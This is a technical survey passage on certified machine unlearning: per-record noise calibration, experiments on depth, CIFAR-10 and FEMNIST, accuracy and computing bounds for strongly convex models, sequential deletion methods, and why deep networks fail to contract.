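NYU Depth V2 contains indoor photographs with the measured distance from the camera to each visible surface. Benarroch and colleagues used 150 photographs for training, 25 for validation and 25 for testing. DINOv2 divides each photograph into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and returns a feature vector for each patch and one for the whole image. Joining each patch's vector to the whole-image vector gives 1,536 features per patch, and a constant feature brings the number of parameters to 1,537. The target is the median depth within the patch. The 150 training photographs provide 38,400 patches, each counted as one record.

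Training the head takes 800 full-batch steps, with λ = 0.1n = 3,840 and a small amount of noise. Unlearning a patch takes 80 more steps on the remaining data, with noise calibrated to that patch. The target δ is 1/n, about 0.000026.

The patches differ greatly in how strongly they influence training. The length of a patch's gradient, averaged over the run, ranges from 3.6 to 254. Benarroch and colleagues set aside the 7% of patches with averages above 60 and picked five from the rest, those with the lowest and highest averages and those at the three quartiles. The table gives the noise added at each unlearning step and the root-mean-square error on the test photographs after unlearning.

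| Deleted patch, by average gradient length | Noise per step at ε = 0.1 | Test error at ε = 0.1 | Test error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.0027 | 0.76 m | 0.55 m |
| Lower quartile | 0.0074 | 1.66 m | 0.58 m |
| Median | 0.0099 | 2.17 m | 0.61 m |
| Upper quartile | 0.014 | 3.00 m | 0.64 m |
| Highest | 0.027 | 5.75 m | 0.89 m |

The noise varies tenfold across these five patches, and 43-fold when the five come from the full range of gradient lengths.

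The test error before unlearning is about 0.55 m, judging by the easiest patch, whose deletion at ε = 1 adds almost no noise. The stricter guarantee at ε = 0.1 raises the error substantially for most patches. It roughly quadruples the error for the median patch, compared with an increase of about 10% at ε = 1. The extra protection is modest, since an observer with a 5% false-alarm rate could detect the deleted patch's influence about 8.5% of the time at ε = 1 and about 5.4% of the time at ε = 0.1.

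A model with an error of 3 m retains little of what it learned. A penalty of λ = 10n shrinks the average prediction on the training patches to an eleventh of the true average depth, yet that model's validation error is still lower, at 2.55 m.

### Comparison with uniform noise

Benarroch and colleagues measured how much individual calibration reduces the noise by computing the level required for each of the 38,400 patches and comparing it with a single level sufficient for any of them. At ε = 0.1, the median patch requires about one-eleventh of the uniform level. The requirement is at most half the uniform level for 98.9% of patches and at most a fifth for 89.6%. The uniform level is so high because of the other 433 patches, which require more than half of it.

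| Test error after unlearning | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 24.1 m | 5.6 m | 3.0 m |
| Individual noise, median request | 2.3 m | 0.75 m | 0.61 m |
| Individual noise, 90% of requests stay below | 4.9 m | 1.25 m | 0.81 m |

All depths in the data are less than 10 m, so a model with an error of 24.1 m is useless. Individual calibration does not reduce this error for the most influential patch.

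The experiment also includes two established methods that treat all records alike, training with differential privacy from the start and the Langevin unlearning of Chien and colleagues. Both clip each record's gradient to a maximum length of 42, which keeps a linear model's loss convex. At ε = 0.1, the test error is 3.7 to 3.9 m for private training and about 5.4 m for Langevin unlearning.

Individual calibration does better for four of the five chosen patches, with errors of 0.8 to 3.0 m, but its error of 5.75 m for the fifth is worse than that of either of the other methods. The fifth patch has an average gradient length close to 60, which individual calibration does not clip. Over all patches, between 50% and 90% of requests end with a lower error than private training gives. Private training has an error of nearly 4 m from the beginning, whereas with individual calibration the error stays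 at 0.55 m until the first request.

With a ridge model this small, the developer could solve for the exact minimum on the retain set and add no noise. The experiment is therefore more a test of the accounting than a recommended way to delete data from such a model.

It also deletes much less than a real request would require. Removing a photograph means deleting all 256 of its patches. Deleting only one leaves the other 255 in the retain set, and each of those records contains the feature vector of the whole image. The certificate extends to groups, but after noise-free training, a developer who has not tracked the photograph's patches as a group has to add up their separate bounds. For 256 typical patches, this would require about 256 times the noise needed for one.

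### How little contraction contributed

Strong convexity guarantees contraction in this experiment, but only by a factor of about 0.999 per step. Over the 800 training steps, cᵀ is about 0.46, so the bound on the effect of the first push falls by only about half. Over the 80 unlearning steps, c^K is about 0.93, so the gap is only guaranteed to shrink by 7%.

If all pushes had the same size, assuming c = 1 would raise the required noise by about half. Individual calibration has a much larger effect, reducing the noise for the median patch by a factor of 11. The weak contraction is also why last-iterate accounting lowers the noise of private training by only 2.4% compared with composition.

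The certificate here mainly requires convexity, which keeps steps on the retain set from increasing the distance between two parameter vectors. Most of the remaining saving comes from measuring how strongly each record actually affected the run.

Raising λ would strengthen the contraction. With λ = n, c^K would fall from 0.93 to about 0.46. But λ also changes the model. Benarroch and colleagues compared the exact ridge solutions on the validation photographs, without any noise or unlearning:

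| λ | Validation error |
|---|---|
| 0.0001n | 0.734 m |
| 0.01n | 0.720 m |
| 0.1n | 0.706 m |
| n | 1.461 m |
| 10n | 2.554 m |

They chose λ = 0.1n because it gives the lowest error. At λ = n, the error doubles before the developer deletes anything. One reason is that the penalty also applies to the weight of the constant feature. The other features have mean zero after rescaling, so this weight alone determines the average prediction, and the penalty multiplies it by n/(n + λ). At λ = n, the average prediction is therefore half the true average depth. Leaving this weight out of the penalty would avoid this underestimate, but the penalty would then no longer guarantee the factor 1 − ηλ in every direction.

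### A classification head

Benarroch and colleagues also tested a head trained without noise, using softmax regression on 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The features again come from DINOv2, and the model classifies 98.1% of test images correctly. The contraction is about as weak as in the depth experiment: cᵀ is around 0.52 over 1,000 steps, and c^K is around 0.94 over 100.

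Individual calibration reduces the noise far more here, since the median image needs 161 times less than the worst one. At ε = 0.1, accuracy after unlearning averages 95.2% over all possible requests, compared with 41.8% for uniform noise. At ε = 1, the figures are 97.8% and 82.0%.

The larger reduction in noise comes from the loss. Once softmax regression classifies an image correctly with high confidence, that image's gradient is close to zero, so it barely changes the parameters. In ridge regression, prediction errors rarely vanish, so most records keep affecting the parameters throughout training. For the 173 training images that the final model misclassifies, the reduction is small, with noise at most 2.2 times lower than the uniform level.

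In the same experiment, Benarroch and colleagues retrained the head eight times, each time leaving out a different image. The true distance between the original and retrained parameters varied by a factor of about 2,000 across the eight images, and the bound on this distance was always between 1.3 and 2.6 times its true value. The large differences in required noise therefore reflect real differences in how much each image influenced the parameters.

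### Training in batches

Full-batch training processes every record at every step, which is impractical for large datasets. Benarroch and colleagues extend the certificate to cyclic mini-batches. The developer divides the data into fixed batches before training and cycles through them in the same order during both training and unlearning. When someone requests a deletion, the developer removes the record from its batch and leaves the other batches unchanged. The actual run and the retraining trajectory then use the same batches at every step, except that one batch lacks the deleted record in the retraining trajectory. If the developer instead filled the gap by moving later records forward, many batches would differ and the sensitivity would no longer depend on the deleted record alone.

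With mini-batches, each record contributes to only one parameter update per pass through the data. For deterministic training, the developer keeps one running number per record and updates it only when the record's batch is used. The update multiplies the number by c once for every step since the last update, then adds the new sensitivity. Noisy ridge training needs more computation than it does without mini-batches, because each batch has its own matrix M and the developer can no longer rely on shared eigenvectors. The developer has to update the covariance of the parameters at every step, but only has to do this calculation once for all later requests.

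The table shows results on the depth data, all with 80 unlearning steps. Each batch version stops once its training error matches the full-batch model's, about 0.79 m.

| Batch size | Training steps | Records processed in training | Records processed in unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 24,900 | 6.4 million | 20,480 |
| 512 | 11,325 | 5.8 million | 40,960 |
| 1,024 | 5,548 | 5.7 million | 81,920 |
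| 2,048 | 2,717 | 5.6 million | 163,840 |
| 38,400 (full batch) | 800 | 30.7 million | 3.1 million |

Training in mini-batches processes about a fifth as many records as full-batch training. Unlearning takes between half a pass and about four passes through the data, compared with 80 for the full batch. When ε is small, and the guarantee therefore strict, larger batches give lower error, so the deletions that need the least computation are also the least accurate.

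With 256 records per batch, there are 150 batches, so 80 unlearning steps may end before reaching the deleted record's batch. The certificate still holds because the noise at the other steps also hides the record's earlier influence. Contraction adds almost nothing to this protection, since the penalty is spread over the 150 batches, which leaves λ = 25.6 at each step and makes c^K about 0.9995.

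### What the noise level reveals

Individual calibration weakens privacy because the noise level depends on the deleted record, and the certificate does not cover what an observer could learn from that level. Benarroch and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the observer knows the level exactly.

The noise level rises with the record's discounted sum of sensitivities, so it reflects how strongly the record influenced training. In the depth experiment, patches rank almost the same by noise level as by average gradient length. If a hospital deleted a patient's record from a model, a high noise level would suggest that the model had predicted this patient's outcome badly, perhaps because the case was unusual. The level does not show that the record was in the training data, because the reference run uses the same level without having trained on the record. Apart from the noise level,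 the released model reveals nothing about the record beyond what ε and δ allow.

The developer cannot hide the noise level completely without losing the benefit of calibrating it to each record. The developer can safely add extra noise at random, because more noise never weakens the certificate, but cannot give any record less than it needs. The most influential record therefore always gets the highest level. To make the levels (ε′, δ′)-indistinguishable between any two records, the developer must give every other record that same level with probability at least e^(−ε′)(1 − δ′), which is just over 90% when ε′ = 0.1 and δ′ is tiny.

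A less demanding option is to reveal the level only roughly. Before seeing any data, the developer fixes a short list of levels, with the highest large enough for any possible request. The developer then rounds each required level up to the next one on the list. If two records receive the same rounded level, their deletions are (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-indistinguishable to an observer who knows the retain set.

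If each level is twice the one before, rounding at most doubles the noise. Seven levels are enough for all 38,400 patches in the depth experiment, so the choice of level reveals less than three bits about the deleted patch. At ε = 0.1, where noise causes most of the error, doubling the noise would raise the median patch's error from about 2.2 m to about 4.2 m. At ε = 1, the error would rise from 0.61 m to less than 0.8 m.

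## Accuracy, computing time and repeated deletions under strong convexity

A developer can certify a deletion from a strongly convex model at almost any ε by adding enough noise. The certificate is useful only if the model stays accurate and the deletion takes less time than retraining. Recent theorems show how accurate the model can stay and how much time deletion can save, both for a single request and for a long series of requests.

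### The accuracy that deletion has to cost

The usual measure of accuracy in this work is excess risk, the expected loss on a new record minus the lowest expected loss that any parameters could achieve. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, asked how low a certified method can keep it when a request may delete any g of n records, including the most damaging choice. With d parameters, and leaving out constants, the answer is

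1/n + (g/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2))

The first term is the sampling error of any model trained on n records, and the second is the excess risk added by deleting g of them. If the g people with the highest values all leave, the average of the remaining values shifts roughly in proportion to g/n. The loss is close to quadratic near its minimum, so the excess risk grows with the square of that shift. With 10,000 records, 100 deletions add about as much excess risk as sampling error does, and 1,000 deletions add 100 times as much.

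The exponential factor reflects how much information about the deleted records the model may keep. Retraining keeps none, so its factor is 1. For a model with 1,537 parameters and ε = 1, the best possible factor is 0.999. Lowering the factor to 0.5 would take an ε of about 530, which is too large to protect anyone. At any useful ε, no certified method is much more accurate than retraining, so the benefit of unlearning has to come from saving time.

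The proof of this limit uses datasets of mostly zeros, plus a small share of records that all equal some vector v. An accurate model must estimate the average, which depends on v. If a request deletes all the nonzero records, the retain set contains only zeros whatever v was, so the certificate requires the model to be much the same for every v. The number of clearly different vectors grows exponentially with d, so ε must grow in proportion to d before the model can contain much information about v. Allowing a positive δ does not improve the rate.

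Regehr and colleagues also compare existing methods for δ = 0. The last column gives an example with a million records, 1,000 parameters, 100 deletions and ε = 1, again without constants.

| Method | Cost of deletion | Cost as a multiple of the sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | d²g²/(ε²n²) | 10,000 |
| Retraining | (g/n)² | 0.01 |
| Gradient descent from the existing model, then noise | (g/n)² | 0.01 |
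| One Newton step, then noise | (g/n)² + d²g⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.0101 |
| Best possible | (g/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 0.00998 |

These rates assume that each record's loss is smooth and strongly convex, with constants that stay fixed as the dataset grows. This assumption fails for ridge regression with about as many parameters as records. The proven upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of the condition number L/m, which is 11 in the earlier example with 38,400 records and normalised inputs.

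### How much time unlearning saves

*The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyses the method in the table's third row, which works like *Descent-to-Delete*. With excess risk of at most α, this method can delete on the order of n√α records, or about a tenth of the dataset for α = 0.01. This limit does not depend on the number of parameters, d, whereas Sekhari and colleagues' earlier guarantee for a Newton step shrank by a factor of d^¼.

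Regehr and colleagues found a mistake in the proof, which treated the gradient of the expected loss as zero at the minimum of the training loss. In the corrected version, Allouah and colleagues report that only numerical constants changed. That version also requires bounded gradients only for the loss without the penalty. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty meets this condition, but the squared loss on an unbounded parameter space does not.

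Unlearning saves a modest amount of time over retraining because gradient descent reduces distances geometrically. Suppose each step contracts the distance to the new minimum by a factor of 0.9, and the model has to end within 0.00001 of it. Retraining from a distance of 1 takes 110 steps. If the deletion moved the minimum by 0.001, unlearning takes 44. Every tenfold reduction in the starting distance saves about 22 steps. A Newton step avoids this slow convergence, but building the Hessian takes on the order of nd² operations, as many as d gradient steps.

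Retraining and gradient descent from the existing model both need the whole retain set. In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) consider a developer who has only the trained model, the forget set and a random sample of the retained records. For the squared loss, they apply a Newton correction, using the sample to estimate the curvature. In the three-point example without a penalty, the deletion moves the minimum from 1.5 to 1.4. If the estimated curvature were 10% too high, the correction would be 0.091 instead of 0.1, an error of 0.009. Fitting a new model to the sample would expose the whole parameter to sampling error, not just the correction.

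Xie and colleagues prove that no estimator with the same information has a better worst-case error rate than their method. The rate includes the error of an ideal estimator and a term that depends on the share of deleted records and on how far the forget data had biased the model. The theory assumes far more deleted records than parameters, so it does not cover the deletion of one person's record. The method also provides no certificate. It is meant to remove the bias that corrupted data cause, and its remaining error still depends on the forget set.

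### Forget data unlike the retain set

Starting from the existing model helps only if that model is close to the new minimum. With the squared loss, a single record with a large enough error can move the minimum arbitrarily far. Suppose a model estimates the average of 1,000 numbers, of which 999 average 5 and the last is 1,000,005. Deleting the last number moves the minimum from 1,005 to 5, so unlearning starts 1,000 away from the new minimum, while retraining from zero starts only 5 away. An average has an exact deletion formula, but the same problem can occur in a regression that needs gradient descent. With the same starting distances and a contraction factor of 0.9, unlearning would take about 50 more steps than retraining.

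The developer can avoid the extra steps by starting from zero, since the certificate depends only on how close the run ends to the new minimum, but this is retraining and saves no computing time. Allouah and colleagues note that attackers can force the extra computation by planting records whose deletion requires it and later requesting that deletion.

Their robust variant changes the original training, before any deletion requests arrive. For each parameter, it sorts the gradient values of all n records, drops the t largest and t smallest, and averages the rest. If the values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000, the ordinary average is 202, but with t = 1 the trimmed average is 3. A few outliers therefore cannot pull the trained model far from the minimum on the retain set. Unlearning then uses ordinary gradient descent and adds noise as before. Its time bound now depends on how well a single model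 can fit all the retained records, measured by their average squared gradient length at the minimum, rather than on the forget data.

In a synthetic regression with 1,000 records, some with shifted targets, unlearning took up to ten times as long without robust training. But the developer has to choose t in advance, and the theorem covers forget sets of at most a third of the data, or less if L is much larger than m. Trimming also reduces the influence of unusual records that nobody wants to delete, so the model may predict similar cases less accurately.

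### Why old errors fade

When requests keep arriving, each deletion starts with the error that earlier ones left behind. If the model is a distance e from the current minimum and a deletion moves that minimum by s, K gradient steps on the retain set bring the model to within c^K(e + s) of the new minimum. If the first request finds the model exactly at the minimum, the error after r requests is at most

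s(c^K + c^(2K) + … + c^(rK)) < s · c^K/(1 − c^K)

This is a geometric series, so the error stays bounded however many requests arrive. The table gives the bound in multiples of s, using c = 50/51 ≈ 0.98.

| Requests so far | 51 steps per request | 5 steps per request | No contraction (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 8.3 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 9.6 | 100 |

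Noise from old requests shrinks in the same way, but because the noise is independent across requests, its variances add. If every request adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total standard deviation never exceeds 1.07 with 51 steps per request, or 2.36 with 5. Without contraction, it reaches 10 after 100 requests.

### A reference run for each request

The noise needed for the certificate depends on the reference model as well as on the errors, so bounding the errors is not enough to limit the noise. Most earlier work compares the current model with one retrained without any of the records deleted so far. All past requests then count as one deletion, which grows with each new request.

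Counterfactual Sequential Unlearning (CoSU), which Benarroch and colleagues introduced for long series of requests, uses a different reference. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla ask for deletion in that order. Carla's certificate compares the current model with the one the developer would have if Carla's data had never been included, but Anna's and Ben's had still been included and then deleted. The two runs differ only in Carla's records. Her certificate remains valid after later deletions because both runs then process the same requests on the same data. Each person gets a certificate, but together the certificates do not guarantee that the model resembles one trained without any of the three people's data.

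The comparison is fair only if the requests are independent. If Ben left because Anna did, he would not have made a request in a world without Anna's data, and the number of requests alone could reveal that Anna had taken part. The developer then has to delete both people's records in one request or, if the requests come at different times, certify them jointly. If all requests in a long series depend on one another, joint certification raises the noise by a factor approaching 1/(1 − c^K), which is 1.6 with 51 steps and 10.6 with 5. Requests must also be independent of the models already released.

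CoSU assumes a fixed limit G on the length of every record's gradient. If m is the strong convexity constant of the total loss, deleting g records leaves a gap of at most gGc^K/m after K steps. Noise with a total standard deviation of gGc^K/(mμ) is therefore enough. This amount depends on the size of the current group, but not on the contents of its records or the number of earlier requests. The model usually already contains some of this noise from earlier deletions, so the developer only has to add the rest.

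Benarroch and colleagues also bound how far the training loss on the retained records exceeds its minimum. If every request deletes at most g records with guarantee μ, the excess after r requests is at most

c^(rK)E₀ + (LG²/2m²) · c^(2K)/(1 − c^K) · [g²/(1 − c^K) + dg²/μ²]

Here E₀ bounds the excess after training, L is the smoothness constant of the total loss, and d is the number of parameters. The first term shrinks with each request and the rest does not depend on r, so the bound levels off. Within the square brackets, the first part comes from the movement of the minimum and the second from noise. In the experiment below, with 1,280 parameters and μ = 0.133, the noise part is thousands of times larger than the movement part. Going from 5 to 51 steps per request lowers the noise part by a factor of about 42.

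### A hundred writers leave

Benarroch and colleagues tested CoSU on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that records who wrote each one. The training set holds 279,306 images by 2,480 writers, each contributing at most 134. A frozen network trained on other photographs supplies 128 features per image, and softmax regression with a ridge penalty predicts the digit from them. The researchers rescaled the features using data from a separate group of writers who never ask for deletion, which avoids the gap that rescaling left in the depth experiment.

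Each request deletes all of one writer's images, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/279,306. The table shows test accuracy over 100 requests. For retraining, the average column gives the accuracy after the last request.

| Method | Before any request | Average | Worst request | Steps per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 88.4% | 88.3% | | 200 |
| CoSU | 88.4% | 87.4% | 86.6% | 51 |
| CoSU | 88.4% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31 |
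| CoSU | 88.4% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 15 |
| CoSU | 88.4% | 81.0% | 77.4% | 5 |
| Private training for the largest writer | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 0 |
| Private training, at most 34 images per writer | 79.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 0 |

CoSU takes a quarter as many steps as retraining and loses about one percentage point of accuracy. Reusing old noise matters most when there are few steps. Without it, the five-step version would average 62.1% instead of 81.0%. CoSU's advantage over private training depends on ε. At ε = 1, the best private model reaches 87.5%, compared with 88.1% for CoSU with 51 steps.

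Contraction contributes much more here, with c^K = 0.36 after 51 steps, than in the depth experiment, where c^K was about 0.93. This benefit depends on a suitable penalty. In a separate test with 50 steps per request, the chosen penalty, λ = 0.01n, gave 88.1% validation accuracy. A penalty about a third as large gave 81.3%, because weaker contraction requires more noise, and one three times as large gave 84.7%.

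The experiment also tested the independence assumption. An attacker who knew all the other records used the released model to guess whether a particular writer's images had been in the training data. For this worst case, the researchers created a writer with 16 copies of one mislabelled image. When one request deleted all 16, the attack reached an estimated μ of 0.15, within the certified 0.30. When eight requests, certified as if independent, deleted two copies each, it reached 0.91. For a real writer with 101 images, the estimate never exceeded 0.14.

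### What the standard reference costs

Benarroch and colleagues compared the computing time of CoSU with that of two methods that use the standard reference. All three methods kept an accuracy of about 88.5% over fifty requests, each deleting one record. They trained the model for 610 steps because *Descent-to-Delete* needs a model close to the minimum.

| Method | Steps at the first request | Steps at the fiftieth | Total, in retraining runs |
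|---|---|---|---|
| CoSU | 5 | 5 | 0.4 |
| *Descent-to-Delete* | 339 | 344 | 28.1 |
| Langevin unlearning | 1 | 24,681 | 1,053 |

The version of *Descent-to-Delete* tested here does not save a noise-free model. Its number of steps hardly grows over repeated deletions, but every deletion takes more than half as long as retraining. It uses most of these steps to get very close to the new minimum, so it needs little noise. When the requests deleted all of a writer's data, it kept 88.5% accuracy with 339 to 349 steps, while CoSU reached 87.2% with 51.

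Langevin unlearning becomes slower than retraining at the third request. Its proof relates each round to the previous one through an inequality that doubles the order α of the Rényi divergence. After several requests, the early bounds have to hold at very high orders, where each step reduces the divergence only slightly. The growth in computing time therefore comes from the method of proof, and the models may be much closer together than the bound guarantees. The table compares only computing time, since CoSU's certificate refers to a different run.

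### Repeated Newton steps

Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, show that noise need not grow under the standard reference either. They delete records one at a time, up to a fixed share of the dataset, from models with a strongly convex penalty and a parameter count proportional to n. For each deletion, they take a few Newton steps on the retain set, then add Gaussian noise before publishing the model.

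A Newton step roughly squares a small error, so errors do not build up over successive deletions. As a simplified example, suppose each deletion moves the minimum by 0.1 and a Newton step turns a distance e into e². If we start from the exact minimum, the errors after the first three deletions are 0.01, 0.0121 and 0.0126, and they level off at 0.0127. This works only while the errors are small, because a starting distance of 2 would grow to 4.

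The number of steps depends on what the developer saves between requests and what the certificate covers. The noise levels below omit constant and logarithmic factors, and T is the number of deletions.

| Saved between requests | Certificate covers | Newton steps per deletion | Noise per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free model | Each release separately | 1 | 1/√n |
| Noise-free model | All releases together | 2 | √T/n |
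| Published model only | Each release separately | 2 | 1/n |
| Published model only | All releases together | 3 | √T/n |

In all four cases, the extra loss on new data compared with exact retraining goes to zero as n grows. If the developer saves only the published model, its noise becomes part of the starting error for the next deletion, so an extra step is necessary. Certifying all releases together protects against an observer who has kept every version, whereas CoSU requires the developer to withdraw the old model. Joint certification requires noise that grows with √T. If T and the number of parameters are both proportional to n, the total length of the noise vector does not shrink as n grows. Shang and colleagues prove that, with their noise levels and stopping rule, none of the four step counts can be lower in the worst case.

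The algorithm approximates each Newton step with the conjugate gradient method, which repeatedly multiplies by the Hessian instead of inverting it. The tests used logistic regression with 1,200 records, 300 parameters and 300 deletions, saving only the published model. On data with very uneven curvature, and with all releases certified together, gradient descent needed at least 125 times as much arithmetic as this algorithm. In 14 of 3,000 deletions, three Newton steps were not enough and the algorithm continued with gradient descent.

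A separate test on data with even curvature measured the distance to the exactly retrained model at the last of 300 deletions. The distance averaged 2.8 before the first Newton step, almost all of it due to noise from the previous release. One step reduced it to 0.12, and the final distance was about 0.00002.

The theory assumes Gaussian features and a deletion order that does not depend on the data. It therefore does not cover cases where the most unusual records are deleted first, or where people decide to request deletion after seeing a released model.

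## Why the training steps of a deep network do not contract

The certificates described so far rely on a convex or strongly convex loss. The loss of a deep network trained end to end is neither, and a network with two weights is enough to show why.

### A network with two weights

The network multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂. For an input of 1 and a target of 1, the squared loss is

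f(w₁, w₂) = ½ (w₁w₂ − 1)²

If one weight were fixed, the loss would be an ordinary regression loss in the other. But training changes both weights, and the loss depends on their product. Its Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on the diagonal and 2w₁w₂ − 1 off the diagonal. At the origin, the eigenvalues are +1 in the direction (1, −1) and −1 in the direction (1, 1). Near the origin, a gradient step with step size η therefore multiplies distances by about 1 − η in the first direction and 1 + η in the second. A smaller step size reduces the stretching but doesn't remove it, because 1 + η is greater than 1 for any positive η.

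Suppose that after the first update on the deleted record, the actual run is at (−0.01, −0.01) and the retraining run is at (0.01, 0.01), a distance of 0.028. Both then train only on the data point above. With η = 0.1, after about 70 steps each weight is within 0.01 of −1 in the actual run and within 0.01 of 1 in the retraining run, so the distance between the runs has grown a hundredfold, to 2.83.

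Both models now predict almost exactly 1, so further training hardly changes either one. *Descent-to-Delete* takes more gradient steps on the retain set, so it cannot close the gap between the two models' weights. Hiding that gap at μ = 0.268 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 10.6, ten times the size of the weights.

### Weight decay does not restore convexity

In ridge regression, any positive penalty makes the loss strongly convex. The same penalty is common in deep learning, where it is called weight decay. Adding (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the two-weight loss raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by λ, so the loss is convex at the origin only if λ is at least 1.

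A penalty this strong prevents the network from fitting the data. For λ below 1, the penalised loss has two minima, where both weights equal √(1 − λ) or both equal −√(1 − λ), and the network predicts 1 − λ at either one. With λ = 0.1, the prediction is 0.9 and the curvature at the origin is still −0.9. Once λ reaches 1, the only minimum is at (0, 0), and the network predicts 0 for every input. Even then, the loss is not convex everywhere. At (2, 2), the curvature in the direction (1, −1) is −3 without the penalty and −2 with λ = 1.

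Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. If only the smoothness constant L of the loss is known, a step with weight decay stretches distances by a factor of at most 1 + η(L − λ). This bound guarantees contraction only if λ exceeds L, that is, if the penalty is larger than the greatest curvature the data can produce.

### Many equivalent minima

If each training step shrank the distance between any two settings of the weights by a factor below 1, the loss could have only one minimum. The two-weight network has infinitely many, because its output depends on the weights only through their product. Multiplying one weight by any nonzero number and dividing the other by the same number leaves that product unchanged, so (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1) fit as well as (1, 1).

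In larger networks, too, different weights can give the same predictions. Swapping two hidden units together with their incoming and outgoing weights does not change any prediction, so a layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ equivalent orderings. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In these networks, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the predictions unchanged. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) shows that the minima of a two-layer network without activations form a smooth surface if the hidden layer is wide enough to fit the target. The loss is constant along this surface, and extra width adds only flat directions.

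Flat directions alone would still allow c = 1, as in ridge regression without a penalty, where the point halfway between two minima is also a minimum. In the two-weight network, however, the minima lie on a curve. The points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both minima, and their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) is 1.061 from each. With η = 0.1, a gradient step moves the midpoint to (1.18, 1.18), which is 1.065 from each. The step leaves the minima where they are, so both distances grow. A different step size would not help, because any move away from the midpoint increases the distance to at least one of the minima. The network therefore fails even the weaker requirement that steps never increase distances.

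### Smoothness fails too

For a smooth non-convex loss with a known smoothness constant L, the developer could at least bound how much each training step expands distances by the factor 1 + ηL. The two-weight network has no such constant. At a minimum (s, 1/s), the larger eigenvalue of the Hessian is s² + 1/s², which is 2 at (1, 1) but about 100 at (10, 0.1). This eigenvalue grows without limit as s increases, so any fixed step size is too large for gradient descent to be stable at some of the minima.

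Restricting the weights gives a finite constant, but not one below 1, as contraction requires. If both weights stay between −2 and 2, the curvature lies between −5 and 13. With η = 0.1, a step can then multiply the distance between two weight settings by up to 1.5. A developer who knows only that L = 13 has to assume a factor of 1 + ηL = 2.3.

ReLU activations remove even this guarantee, because their slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the input crosses zero. For example, a single unit might output w if w is positive and 0 otherwise, again with a target of 1. The gradient of the loss is −0.999 at w = 0.001 and 0 at w = −0.001. One step with η = 0.1 moves the positive weight to about 0.101 and does not change the negative one. The distance between them grows by a factor of about 51, and this factor increases without limit as the starting weights get closer together on opposite sides of zero. In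 later steps, the positive weight approaches 1 while the negative one stays at −0.001.

Smooth activations remove the jump but not the negative curvature or the unbounded positive curvature, both of which the two-weight network has without any activation function. Some analyses of non-convex unlearning simply assume a smoothness constant. Mu and Klabjan's *Descend or Rewind?* does this, and it certifies further descent from the trained model only for strongly convex losses.

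### What this does to the gap bound

The recursion dₖ₊₁ ≤ c·dₖ + Δₖ holds for any loss with a factor c, and the developer can still measure the sensitivities Δₖ along the actual run. The difficulty is the size of c, because its effect compounds over training. The table assumes 1,000 steps and pushes of equal size s.

| Factor c | Effect of an early difference after 1,000 steps | Bound on the gap |
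|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | multiplied by 0.00004 | 100s |
| 1 | unchanged | 1,000s |
| 1.01 | multiplied by about 21,000 | 2.1 million s |

A factor of 1.01 requires very little negative curvature. For example, a step size of 0.01 gives this factor where the curvature is −1, as at the origin of the two-weight network.

When c exceeds 1, most of the increase in required noise comes from training, before anyone asks for deletion. Benarroch and colleagues assume that c is at most 1, but their noise formula also holds for larger values because their accounting for deterministic training uses c only to limit how far a step can stretch distances. For a given gap at the end of training, 80 noisy unlearning steps need only about 40% more noise per step with c = 1.01 than with c = 1. But after 1,000 training steps, the bound on the gap itself is about 2,100 times larger with c = 1.01 than with c = 1.

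Litman derives an exact equation for the difference between two runs on different data, which holds without convexity. With the roles of the two datasets arranged as in the earlier proof, it is

θₖ₊₁ − θ′ₖ₊₁ = (I − ηAₖ)(θₖ − θ′ₖ) − η∇ℓᵢ(θₖ)

where Aₖ is the Hessian of the retain loss, averaged along the straight line between the two runs. In the two-weight example, the runs are at (a, a) and (−a, −a), and the average curvature along the line between them is a² − 1. It rises from about −1 to 0 as the runs approach their minima, so the stretching gradually stops. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a constant factor of 1.01 would allow the initial distance of 0.028 to reach 593. The actual distance levels off at 2.83.

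A developer cannot use this equation to get a tighter bound, because one end of the line lies on the retraining trajectory. The Hessian at the trained model gives the curvature only at the other end, and the curvature in between can be quite different.

Litman also considers training with infinitely small steps, where only negative curvature can drive two runs apart. The bound on the gap between them then grows exponentially with the total negative curvature encountered over time. With steps of finite size, positive curvature above 2/η also increases the distance between runs. Real networks could therefore violate the contraction condition in two ways, and researchers have measured both.

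### Negative curvature in trained networks

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs of language models with 43 to 787 million parameters, and finds negative curvature throughout training. After warm-up, the phase in which the step size rises gradually, the most negative eigenvalue was at most about a tenth as large as the largest positive one. These figures account for the optimiser's rescaling of each parameter's step and include weight decay. The paper attributes earlier reports of small negative eigenvalues to Sagun and colleagues, who studied much smaller networks in 2016 and 2017.

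Suppose plain gradient descent runs at a step size of 2/L, where L is the greatest curvature at the current parameters. Negative curvature a tenth the size of L then multiplies small parameter differences along its direction by 1.2 per step, and negative curvature 0.5% the size of L multiplies them by 1.01. This growth compounds over successive steps.

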